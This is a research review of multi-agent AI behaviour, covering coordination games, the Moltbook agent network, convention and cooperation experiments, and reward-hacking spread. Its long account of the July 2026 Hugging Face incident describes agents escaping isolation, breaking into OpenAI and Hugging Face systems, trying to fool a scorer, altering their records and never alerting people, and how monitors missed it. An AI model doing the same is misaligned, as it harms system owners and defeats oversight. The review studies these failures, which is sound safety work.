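In one game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog behind a wall, and Bob has to guess which it is. The pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off without losing points, but the two have never agreed what the light means. If Bob guesses at random, their average score is 0. Alice can instead give up 5 points to remove the wall, which guarantees them 10 − 5 = 5 points.

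Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the light to mean "cat", so it did well with copies of itself, but GPT-5.2 took the light to mean "dog". In one game between them, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that the choice was arbitrary but used the light anyway, and the pair lost.

The paper's results are more mixed than the summary by Abrahamsson and colleagues, which says that agents coordinate well with copies of their own model and poorly across models. Even with copies of themselves, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast had high failure rates in seven of the nine games. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 that its partner was a copy, the share of games in which it safely removed the wall fell from about 75% to 5%. It behaved as if both copies would find the same meaning natural, but they didn't. When models wrote programs to play the games, even those from separate runs of the same model often clashed.

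Being alike also helps only when agents need to make the same choice. In another of the games, two agents must pass each other in a tunnel with a narrow section, and neither gets through if both wait or both enter. Anthropic's 18 identical branch names are a milder case of the same problem. Mixing models could therefore reduce such clashes but make agents more likely to misread one another's signals.

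Hayler and colleagues found a partial remedy. When they gave all the agents a short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions, the agents consistently took the safe 5 points in the cat-and-dog game. But the instruction made them too cautious in a ten-round game, where they could have earned more by establishing a shared meaning.

Newer models do much better. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents two hours to write and test a program that could play a cooperative game with an unfamiliar partner. In one kitchen game, programs trained by a standard method scored 194 when paired with themselves and −30 with programs from other training runs. Those written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 231 and 218. Programs written by different model families also mostly worked well together, especially those by GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, though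 programs by weaker models did worse.

Better models may not explain all of the improvement, because the earlier study had models write each program in a single attempt, without testing it. The instructions also mattered. When Chirra and colleagues asked for the highest score with an identical partner, the more capable models wrote programs that relied more on their own conventions, and the gap between familiar and unfamiliar partners grew. Developers who want agents to work well with unfamiliar partners may have to instruct them to do so. Both studies used games in which the partners share one score, so they don't show whether a Claude agent and a GPT agent with contradictory tasks would resolve their conflict as readily as three copies of Mythos 5.

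## Moltbook and other agent populations without a common task

The agents in Anthropic's experiments had a job to do or a decision to make, but the far larger population on Moltbook, a social network that opened in late January 2026, had no task except to take part. The site works like Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and topic communities called "submolts", but only agents may post, and people may only watch. Within days, agents appeared to be crowning kings, issuing currencies and founding a religion with a crustacean theme. Researchers disagree about whether this was the start of a society or just text that resembles one. In controlled experiments, populations of agents have formed norms, but under conditions that Moltbook mostly lacked.

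### Who ran the agents

Matt Schlicht built Moltbook with the help of an AI agent, according to *Exploring Silicon-Based Societies* (Lin, Shih and colleagues, 2026). The agents mostly ran on OpenClaw, free software that keeps an agent active on its owner's computer and works with whichever language model the owner picks. Owners who wanted an agent to join gave it a file of instructions from Moltbook. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the instructions were to fetch a second file from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and follow it step by step. The steps were to check the feed and perhaps comment on a post or write one. So the agents returned because of a timer, and Moltbook's operators could change what the whole population did by editing one file.

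The size of the population depends on what one counts. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) records that Moltbook at one point claimed more than 2.8 million agents on its homepage. Zerhoudi and colleagues found only 120,811 that had written a post by 9 March, and most didn't stay long. Of the agents with at least five posts or comments, 93% had gone silent before the last two days of the 40-day study.

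In early February, the security company Wiz found Moltbook's database unprotected and counted about 17,000 human accounts behind 1.5 million claimed agents, or 88 agents per account (Li, 2026, *The Moltbook Illusion*). The same flaw let anyone post as any agent. The site went offline for about 44 hours, and owners then had to log their agents back in.

Meta bought Moltbook in March, according to a Reuters report that Zerhoudi and colleagues cite. The agents kept posting. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026, revised in October) analyses over 4 million posts, about three times as many as Zerhoudi and colleagues had collected by 9 March. But conversation peaked early, with half of the comments from the first 60 days coming in the first nine, according to *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026).

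### How much of it came from people

Li tried to separate agents that acted on their own from agents that a person had told to post. An agent that follows its timer should post at fairly regular intervals, whereas people prompt their agents irregularly. For each of 7,807 agents with at least three posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Li treated a ratio below 0.5 as a sign that the agent acted on its own and a ratio above 1 as a sign that a person had prompted it. By this test, 27% of the agents looked independent, 37% looked prompted and the rest were unclear.

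Li also looked for the origins of six sensations that had spread beyond the site. Three began with agents whose timing was irregular, one with an agent whose timing was mixed, and two with agents that had posted too little to classify. Li concludes that the sensations were "overwhelmingly human-driven", a stronger claim than three cases out of six can support. However, Li found no sensation that clearly began with an agent acting alone.

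The timing test is unreliable because irregular timing can come from a script as easily as from a person. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined 100 of the most active agents and found that 99 had irregular timing, but they took this as a sign of automation. The busiest agent performed 58,995 actions, typically 0.012 seconds apart, which is too fast for a person to have prompted each one.

Li's best check on the method also has a problem. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the outage, 88% had irregular timing, compared with 37% overall, as one would expect if people had just logged them back in. But the outage itself can make a regular agent look irregular. An agent with ten 4-hour gaps between posts and one 44-hour gap has a ratio of about 1.5, well over Li's threshold. Unless Li excluded the outage from the calculation, some of those early returners may have been independent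 agents.

There is more direct evidence that people were involved. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most widely shared screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on the site. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) also reported that people appeared to be posing as agents. It is still unknown how much of the ordinary traffic was written by people.

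### A society, or only its outward forms

Several studies of the site's first weeks describe the beginnings of a society. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Humans welcome to observe*, sorted posts by subject and found tokens (tradable digital currencies), manifestos and claims to rule. Lin and colleagues studied how agents described their communities, while Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, looked for shared norms. Researchers who followed the replies between agents, including Zerhoudi and colleagues and Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, were less impressed.

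| Study | Data | Method | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 44,411 posts, up to 31 January | A language model labelled each post by topic and harmfulness | Claims to rule and token promotion drew the most votes |
| Lin and colleagues | 12,758 community descriptions, of which they kept 4,162 | Software grouped similar descriptions, and a language model helped to interpret the groups | A "silicon economy" and communities about coordination |
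| Feng and colleagues | One month of activity by 148,000 agents | Analysis of motives, norms, rewards and emotion | Agents adopted local norms and enforced them |
| Holtz | The first 3.5 days | Map of who replied to whom | Many separate reactions, little sustained conversation |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days | Analysis of replies, votes and changes to the site's instructions | 91% of authors never commented in their own threads |

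The "silicon economy" is the weakest of these findings. It is based on phrases such as "risk management" and "prediction markets" in community descriptions, but a community can be described as a prediction market even if nobody places bets there. Many communities may have existed in name only. Lin and colleagues discarded 8,317 descriptions as copies of a template, and Jiang and colleagues found that 6,985 communities appeared within one hour on 30 January.

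Some of the tokens had a market outside the site. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 12,470 Ethereum addresses in the posts and confirmed transactions for 3,529 of them. We can't tell from this whether agents or people decided to trade. Jiang and colleagues' example of an economic post announces a token called $CLAWS and is signed "Rishik (Computational Biologist)".

Government consisted largely of agents that declared themselves king and others that mocked or followed them. The most popular post had 316,857 upvotes, 25 times the number of agents that had by then posted or founded a community. Either many agents that had done neither voted, or someone used a script to add votes. Political posts made up only 1.4% of the total, while greetings and small talk made up 32%.

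The case against calling Moltbook a society is stronger, because it rests on how agents responded to one another's posts. In human online communities, typically 22–60% of links are reciprocal, meaning that both members have replied to each other at some point. On Moltbook the figure was 3.3%. In 86% of the threads with comments, no comment received a reply. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because Zerhoudi and colleagues' software could not collect every deeper reply, except in about 7,000 busy threads that it revisited. Averages can also hide a small community that works. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* reports that the most active 1% of agents wrote 32% of all posts, and with activity this concentrated, a few hundred agents in real conversation would barely affect the averages.

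De Marzo and colleagues found that activity and popularity on Moltbook follow many of the statistical patterns seen in human communities, with a few members and posts attracting most of the attention. This fits either view, because such patterns can arise wherever a feed promotes what is already popular, whether or not its readers understand the posts.

### What would tell them apart

Members of a society change their behavior in response to one another. An agent that has just read twenty posts in a community will probably write something similar, so the norms Feng and colleagues describe might last only as long as the posts stay in its context. Researchers would need to run experiments to find out. In a 2013 experiment on a human website, Muchnik and colleagues gave randomly chosen posts one upvote and found that this made further upvotes 32% more likely. The same experiment on Moltbook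 could show whether an agent writes more of whatever earns it votes. A second experiment could run the same models with the same instructions but hide the other agents' posts. If kings and tokens still appeared, they would come from the models' training or instructions rather than from the agents' influence on one another.

Changes to Moltbook's instructions are the nearest thing to an experiment so far. Zerhoudi and colleagues identified six changes from 41 archived copies. Agents' behaviour changed at once when the site imposed hard limits, such as a cap on how often they could post. They ignored general advice to upvote good posts until it became an explicit step in the checklist. This counts against the idea that the agents form a society, at least for voting, because they adopted the custom only when the operator added it to a list. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026)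 also found plenty of interaction but little lasting influence. Tokens spread quickly across thousands of posts, but The Decoder's *Moltbook's alleged AI civilization is just a massive void* reports the researchers' view that such coordination stays brittle without shared memory or lasting authorities.

Moltbook's agents may have had no need of one another. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) describes how, from May 2026, OpenAI agents working on separate web-research tasks found a way to write to a nearly abandoned German programming wiki. They made about 17,000 edits under more than 3,700 names they chose themselves, sharing answers and ways around their restrictions. Nobody had told them to socialise, but another agent's notes could help them finish a task. The agents in the attack on Hugging Face, which shared a concrete goal, organised themselves much further.

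### The naming game

Controlled experiments avoid the question of who is typing. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), which *Science Advances* published in 2025, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had populations of agents play a game about choosing a name. Typically there were 24 agents. Each round has four steps:

1. A program picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent chooses a name from the same short list, such as Q or M, without seeing the other's choice.
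3. If the names match, both agents gain points. If not, both lose points.
4. Each agent adds the two choices and the result to a short record of its own recent rounds, which it will see the next time it plays.

The agents do not know that they belong to a population, and they cannot see what the others are doing. At first, most pairs choose different names. An agent that has recently met several partners who chose M has a reason to try M, which makes M a better choice for whoever meets it next. Eventually nearly every agent uses the same name. The shared name is a convention, like driving on the left, because each agent does best to follow it as long as the others do.

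When there are only two names, one can win far more than half the time. M won all 40 runs against Q, and X won all 40 against Y. F won 24 of 40 against J, which is weak evidence of bias, since a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time.

Sometimes a population settles on an option because every agent already prefers it. When the agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, they favoured A before they had played a round, and the population settled on A. But Ashery and colleagues also found collective biases where agents with no history showed no preference. This can happen if agents respond differently to failure depending on what they chose. Suppose that agents begin by choosing Q and M equally often, but after a mismatch, those that chose Q switch 60% of the time and those that chose M switch only 50% of the time. Each mismatch then tends to increase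 M's share. Testing a single agent with no history would show no preference between the two letters. The test could reveal the bias if the agent were given an invented history of failures, but the tester would have to think of doing that.

Ashery and colleagues then added committed agents, which always chose a rival name regardless of the outcome. A few of these usually just lose points. Above a critical number, however, ordinary agents meet them often enough to switch, and each switch makes the rival name more attractive to the rest. The critical number depended on the model and on which name the population had already adopted, since a minority succeeds more easily when it promotes the name that the population leans towards anyway. In a similar experiment with people, Centola and colleagues (2018) found that a committed minority of about 25% was enough.

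This may be a problem for open populations, because one owner can run many agents. Someone trying to overturn a convention among 1,000 agents could register several hundred that never switch, and on Moltbook the average account already had 88 agents. But the naming game rewards agents only for matching and gives them no other goal. A convention would be harder to overturn if agents had their principals' reasons to keep it.

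### Information that only the group holds

A shared convention makes agents more alike, but a group may also need its members to do different things that fit together. Christoph Riedl's *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) offers a way to measure this. It uses information theory, which measures in bits how much one thing helps to predict another. The information that two agents, *A* and *B*, give about an outcome *Y* has four parts:

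I(*A*, *B*; *Y*) = redundancy + unique to *A* + unique to *B* + synergy

Redundancy is information about an outcome that you could get from either agent alone, while synergy is information you can get only from both together. Suppose that two agents each choose heads or tails at random, and the outcome is whether they match. Knowing one agent's choice doesn't help you predict the outcome, but if you know both choices, you know the outcome. The pair therefore provides one bit of information about the outcome, and all of it is synergy. Riedl applies this idea over time, asking whether the agents' present choices jointly predict the group's future better than they do separately.

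The agents played a guessing game in which each chose a number and the sum had to equal a hidden target. They could not communicate and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Acting alike is a handicap in this game. If ten agents' total is 10 too high and each lowers its number by 10, the total becomes 90 too low.

In groups with no special instructions, the agents showed strong synergy over time but were poorly aligned with one another. When Riedl gave each agent a different persona, the agents settled into stable, distinct behaviour. When Riedl also told them to think about what the others might do, their choices began to complement one another in pursuit of the target. A group can therefore show synergy, acting as more than a collection of individuals, and still be bad at its task.

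### Why size matters

Norms also need enforcement, and methods that work among a few agents can fail among many. Wu and Xiao (2026) explain why in *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*. They estimate the effect of a method such as gossip by multiplying the share of decisions it reaches by how strongly agents respond when it does. If a cheated agent warns four others, the warning reaches everyone else in a group of five but fewer than one in a thousand in a group of 5,000.

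Wu and Xiao first tested this with simple programs that followed fixed rules. As the population grew a hundredfold, the share of decisions that relevant gossip reached fell from 75% to 1.3%, and gossip almost stopped deterring bad behaviour. A public record that everyone could read still reached about 93% of decisions. The population at which gossip failed was proportional to the number of agents each report reached multiplied by how long the report lasted. Direct repayment of favours failed at a smaller population, between 20 and 40 agents, because the same two agents seldom met again. It kept working at every size up to 100,000 if each agent dealt only with a fixed set of neighbours.

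Societies of language models had the same problem. In a group of eight, agents punished a cheat ten times after hearing about it, and some punishments set off others. In a group of 64, gossip reached none of the 945 decisions. The wording of reports also mattered. When agents read that five participants had complained about a partner, the stated size of the population made a detectable difference only if the message also gave the percentage.

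Moltbook's "karma" scores were a kind of public record, but the highest score belonged to an agent with only four posts. A public record can't be used to enforce anything if it doesn't reflect how agents behave.

### Avoiding a shared loss

Populations may also have to cooperate to prevent a disaster that would hurt them all. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five mostly small or inexpensive models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, in a game modelled on climate change. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool, then sees what the others contributed. If the pool reaches 120 units, players keep what they have left. If it falls short, they all lose their remaining units with probability *p*.

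An equal share of the target is 20 units, which leaves each player with 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40(1 − *p*) units on average, where *p* is the risk. Meeting the target is therefore better for the group only when the risk is above 50%. At a risk of 10%, players who contribute nothing keep 36 units on average, so meeting the target leaves each player 16 units worse off.

The models' apparent cooperation was mostly an equal division of the cost. Four of the five paid roughly an equal share at every level of risk above zero, and four paid even when there was no risk. In separate questions, several correctly identified which choice would earn more at a given risk, but this hardly affected what they paid. When Huynh and colleagues told the models that only their own earnings mattered, most paid less at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna paid little at low risk and its full share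 at high risk.

This habit works well among copies of the same model but badly in mixed groups. If everyone plans to pay exactly 20, the group has no margin, so one player skipping the last round leaves the pool at 118 and puts everyone's savings at risk. The models also kept paying when their partners' fixed behaviour made paying pointless.

Huynh and colleagues then calculated which models would spread if agents tended to copy whoever earned more. Within a single group of six, the model that contributed least always earned more than its partners, so it spread, and the group met its target less often. In a population of 30 that mixed at random, the model that contributed exactly its share did best at moderate and high risk, because players that contributed less also ended up in groups that failed. A company that ran one small team and kept only its highest earners would therefore select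 the agents most likely to make the team fail.

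## The Hugging Face incident, in which 1,200 agents organised themselves

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a shared channel and began to work as a group. Unlike the agents on Moltbook, they had tasks to complete, many of which were impossible. Within days, without any person asking for it, the group had coordinators, rules about who owned what, and members that gave up their own tasks to help the rest.

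The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tests of how well a model can exploit flaws in software. In each test, an agent has to retrieve a piece of data called a flag to prove it has broken in. The agents got past the controls that isolated them and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also altered some records of what they had done.

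The fullest account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who spent six days at OpenAI. It reports that the agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

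### From a request for help to a division of labour

On the evening of 8 July, one agent concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed that other agents were using the same service to install software, so it left a short note there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Some agents had started a different message board about five hours earlier, but it never became as popular. The founder of the main board apparently didn't realise that its note had started the exchange, and reasoned that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time.

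The agents soon found a shortcut that gave them the flag for any task. They had read the research paper that describes ExploitGym, and concluded from it that the scorer would check the record of their work and reject any flag obtained by the wrong route. The group therefore spent the next few days trying to fool that check. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so an agent could have earned full marks by submitting a flag obtained through the shortcut.

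About ten hours after the first note, a new agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget, so it could run for longer. The founder sent this successor a file of notes and handed over its research. The successor wrote in its reasoning that there were "too many duplicate efforts" and began to assign work. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to other agents. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that traced back to the successor. Because the sample was small, the true share could be from about 17% to 48%.

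The successor was influential, but it did not run the group. Other agents sent about 90% of the assignments, and still others led the attack on Hugging Face. In late July, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that outsiders were asking, among other things, whether a "top-level agent" had known what its subagents were doing. The investigation found no agent in that position. OpenAI had started the agents separately, and any authority an agent had came from the others' willingness to follow it.

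### Rules that the agents made

Agents gave themselves names, often based on their tasks, and labelled their messages as questions, requests or results. Some habits arose more than once. One agent created a personal mailbox on 9 July, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent created one because the main list of messages had become too long, apparently without knowing about the first. It told others to reply there, and other agents copied the idea.

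The agents also developed rules for shared property. An agent could declare itself the owner of something, post HOLD to ask others to leave it alone, or post VETO to block a proposal. In one case, a file that a team needed disappeared and its owner wasn't answering. A second agent had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace the file. It looked up what the team had done in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and restored the file when no one posted a veto. The owner later returned and thanked it.

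Excluding files, only about 5% of the messages were explicitly about coordination, such as assignments, holds and vetoes. Over half shared information or ideas, and more than a quarter asked for something. The investigators' software sorted messages by how they began, so it probably missed some instructions inside other messages. Still, the agents seem to have relied more on reading what others had found than on telling one another what to do.

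Anyone could post under any name, and on 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an action it hadn't intended. Some agents responded by signing their messages cryptographically. Each published a key that others could use to check that later messages came from the same sender. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. Agents checked signatures less reliably than they signed messages, and at least one seems to have acted on a signed message without verifying it.

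### Agents that risked their own tasks

OpenAI's system shut each agent down after it submitted its answer, so agents could learn how the scorer worked only as a group, with some arranging to leave information behind when they submitted. This gives some support to the investigators' judgment that the group achieved things that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have. However, they didn't compare the group with a single agent on the same total budget, as Kim and colleagues did when testing teams.

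Experiments of this kind could ruin a volunteer's own task. The successor assigned some agents as recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and urged them to take part. One agent promised to run an experiment and then tried to delay it. A recruiter pressed it to keep its word, arguing that the result would "save hundreds", and the agent appears to have eventually run the experiment. Another agent agreed to test a procedure that might crash its machine and then fell silent. Within ten minutes, other agents had posted warnings not to repeat the test.

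Many volunteers reasoned that they had little to lose, because they had already seen their flag by the forbidden route and expected the scorer to disqualify them. In fact, an agent that knew its flag could have passed by submitting it, so some volunteers gave up a certain success.

Not every agent made this choice. The agent that first proposed leaving information behind planned an ambitious version, then estimated that this had a more than 10% chance of spoiling the agent's own task and would add little to what the group already knew. It removed its experiment minutes before submitting.

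### Where coordination broke down

The agents often wrote as if they belonged to a well-run organisation with teams, deadlines and approval procedures, but their coordination was uneven. One agent announced a risky plan and said that it would proceed unless somebody objected, but allowed only about 40 seconds for this. Another found that somebody had overwritten its work despite a HOLD instruction. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes a message complaining that an agent was blocking a shared queue and had "ignored our pause requests".

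Rules that worked could also make behaviour worse. In a case OpenAI describes, an agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and stopped. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on, although neither its user nor OpenAI had authorised anything.

The group never reached its main goal, a general way to make the scorer accept answers to impossible tasks. The agents found little that helped when they attacked Hugging Face. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many agents stopped at once, including the attack's most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended these agents' runs, and don't know whether the group would otherwise have succeeded. Activity had already fallen sharply when Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out on 13 July.

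### Why agents joined, and why none warned anybody

Like other early reports, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* said the models had hacked Hugging Face "to steal the answers to a benchmark". To check this, Wijk and colleagues had AI analysts read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July. Most agents gave several reasons for joining.

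| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

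The analysts judged that about 60 agents were motivated mainly by the scorer and about 30 by solutions or other agents' records. Wijk and colleagues conclude that agents mostly wanted to understand the scorer, while OpenAI still names the search for solutions as a primary driver. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because an agent that wanted to see earlier attempts could have been looking for solutions or for information about the scorer. The investigators had no time to check the classifications carefully.

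Only a quarter of these agents joined because of an assignment or a division of labour. Most seem to have read the board, seen what others were doing and found a way to contribute. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the height of the attack, over 90% joined. Helping others was a less common reason for joining than one might expect, given how freely the agents shared discoveries even when doing so did nothing for their own tasks. The investigators saw little free-riding. An agent lost almost nothing by posting what it knew, whereas in the fishing experiments that Hammond and colleagues describe, one agent's gain was another's loss.

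Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and sometimes questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI found that some refused to take part, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical". In another case, an agent asked the group for consent to send the owner of a dataset a polite email requesting access, and another agent vetoed the email as manipulation of a real person. The objector appears to have been the one whose discoveries had opened the way for the attack, and its ethical objections did not extend to the break-in.

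No agent warned a person, and a search of all the records found only three to six that considered it. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and others that they had no way to reach anybody, though none looked for one. A few raised their concerns on the message board instead, as if the group were the proper authority. Hundreds of agents had seen enough to raise the alarm, but having so many agents didn't provide more oversight.

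### How much the investigators could establish

Wijk and colleagues eventually had about 1,300 agent records, which they estimate cover more than 90% of the activity on the board. Their first sets of records covered only about 30%, and for weeks they took "PHASEONE", the first part of the successor's name, for a phase in one of the group's projects. They learned only on their third visit that it was an agent. Someone who had seen only the messages might have missed the most important coordinator.

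The records were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind some of the attackers. These analysts produced more than a thousand pages and made errors that went unnoticed for some time. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues warn that this may have made the group look more impressive and better coordinated than it was. They saw no sign that the analysts lied, but aren't confident they would have noticed.

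The message count and the quoted messages are firmer evidence than the accounts of who influenced whom. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, and the investigators couldn't run the main model to test their explanations. The agents had altered at least 7% of the records, though all the alterations the investigators found were small and obvious tests.

### Conditions that favoured a group

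The clearest condition for the agents' coordination was that some tasks seemed impossible. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tests, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that solve their task submit the answer and stop, so those that can't have more time to find other agents, as well as a reason to keep searching. Some agents had budgets large enough to run for days, and OpenAI found that agents that reasoned for longer drove most of the incident.

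The agents were also well placed to understand one another, because nearly all ran on the same model, some had identical tasks, and all expected to be graded by the same scorer. They may have learned to collaborate during training. OpenAI trains some agents to delegate work and communicate, and believes that this habit spread to settings where agents were supposed to work alone. Its monitors found that unauthorised communication increased during a training run that contributed to the main model. This makes OpenAI's explanation plausible, but nobody has reported training the same model without the collaborative exercises to see whether the behaviour disappears.

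A group can start even more simply, without any agent trying to contact another. OpenAI reports that unauthorised communication often began when an agent left a note for itself and others found it. Abrahamsson and colleagues found much the same thing in their November 2026 experiment with split arithmetic problems. In two independently built copies of the experiment, pairs of GPT-6 Astra agents solved 49 and 47 of 50 problems when they shared a store for notes, but none when they had the same instructions and private stores.

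The agents wrote notes just as often when no other agent could read them. In the records that included reasoning, none of the 100 GPT-6 Astra agents that had read another agent's note mentioned any other agent. They seem to have been looking up a missing number without considering where it came from.

Other models shared less because they rarely wrote anything down. Gemini 3.7 Flash agents given half a problem left no notes in 100 runs of the original version. But when the researchers placed the missing number in the store beforehand, the agents found and used it every time. A model that seems safe because it doesn't coordinate in a test may still do so when another agent leaves notes.

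The size of the effect is less certain. When the second researcher wrote new instructions from scratch, GPT-6 Astra pairs solved only 13 of 50 problems, although a difference in the model's settings may explain part of the drop. The experiment also reproduces only the first step of the July incident. Its agents passed numbers to one another by accident, while those on the message board knew other agents were present and used that knowledge to organise themselves.

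### The comparison with crowds in disasters

Simon, who works at Microsoft Security and previously studied how people communicate in emergencies, compares the agents to a crowd in a disaster. When phones or official channels fail, people gather on whatever channel still works. They form new groups, settle on conventions, and make some sacrifices to help strangers. Simon finds each of these patterns in the July incident and several of them among the OpenAI agents on the German wiki.

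The comparison has two weaknesses. The agents hadn't lost their usual means of communication, because OpenAI had never given them any. The two incidents also involved models from the same company with related training, so they are not independent examples. Simon accepts the second point, and treats it as unproven that the models learned to organise from human accounts of emergencies.

Pressure alone does not produce cooperation either. Simon cites Silo-Bench, a set of tasks that agents can solve only by pooling what they know. Agents communicated actively in more than 1,600 runs but often failed to combine their information, and groups of fifty or more never solved the hardest tasks. Many of the July agents, by contrast, could use another agent's discovery as soon as they read it, without having to combine information from fifty others.

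Simon's most useful contribution is to separate three things that a group can do well or badly: coordinate its members, hold accurate beliefs, and stay within its permissions. The July agents became better at coordinating while failing at the other two. Signatures helped them establish who had made a claim, but not whether it was true. Their confidence that the scorer would inspect their records came from one research paper, and their agreement with one another about it added no new evidence.

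They corrected other mistakes quickly. The agents' machines sometimes restarted in waves, and one agent announced when the next wave would come. When it didn't come, other agents soon rejected the forecast. Every agent could see whether its machine had restarted, but none could observe the scoring. Simon suggests that better signatures might even help a false belief spread, because agents could be sure it came from a trusted source.

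### The signs that OpenAI missed

The July message board followed an earlier one. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in a training run left a note on 12 May asking whether another agent had a file it needed. Other agents found such notes the next day and began to leave their own. An internal team saw an agent using the board in late May.

On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a group of agents using the same service as an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. A week later the agents' activity crashed the service, and this time responders found that agents had taken control of it. They repaired the weaknesses they knew about and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were leaving messages again within a day.

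Some employees saw agents communicating, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the board or understand its importance. They treated the outage as a security problem and made repairs that would have been sensible if a software flaw had been the only danger. The repairs didn't affect the agents' tendency to look for one another, and the main model had been in training while the earlier board existed. OpenAI says it is still reviewing why the warnings didn't lead to an earlier response. It linked its agents to the attack only on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had locked them out.

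OpenAI has since made several changes:

- It monitors the written reasoning of all agents that use tools in training and tests, if their model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.
- Serious alerts go straight to researchers and security engineers, who should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.
- Clearer rules state who must respond to a warning and who can stop or restart a run.
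- Agents work in more strictly separated environments.
- Training increasingly rewards agents for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, and teaches them to distrust unauthorised instructions.

OpenAI also paused some training, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI already knew about this incident when it improved its monitoring, so the monitors may do less well on a new kind of group behaviour. The protections on customers' agents also seem to matter. The instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT could reduce the main tendency behind the incident, attacking infrastructure during ExploitGym, more than a hundredfold.

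Rewarding agents for stopping deals most directly with the impossible tasks, since an agent that can safely report failure has less reason to look for help. Teaching agents to distrust one another is harder to get right. An agent should have ignored the GO message but heeded the veto of the email. Both came from peers with no official authority, so general suspicion, which Anthropic also argued against, would not help agents tell the two apart. OpenAI's training will have to teach agents to stop when a peer gives them a good reason, without treating a peer's approval as permission to go ahead.

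## How cheating and ideas spread from one agent to another

Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face joined after reading what others were doing. Nearly all of them ran on the same model, so it is unclear from the incident whether they copied one another or would each have done the same alone. Researchers have since tested copying directly by controlling what each agent sees. Agents do copy cheating and, less readily, beliefs and goals, but how far these spread depends heavily on the model, the task and the instructions.

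### A test that honest code cannot pass

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied reward hacking, in which agents get a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. Vaid ran 17 experiments and recorded the design and predictions of each in advance. Every agent received a programming problem and a file of tests for its code, including one test with a wrong expected answer. For example, the test might require 13 when the right output was 12, so any correct program would fail it.

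The instructions prohibited agents from bypassing the tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and required them to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. Honest agents either submitted correct code that failed the faulty test or reported the test. A cheating agent might add a line that returned 13 for that test's input.

Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' earlier code, with each piece marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work and 7% of agents working alone.

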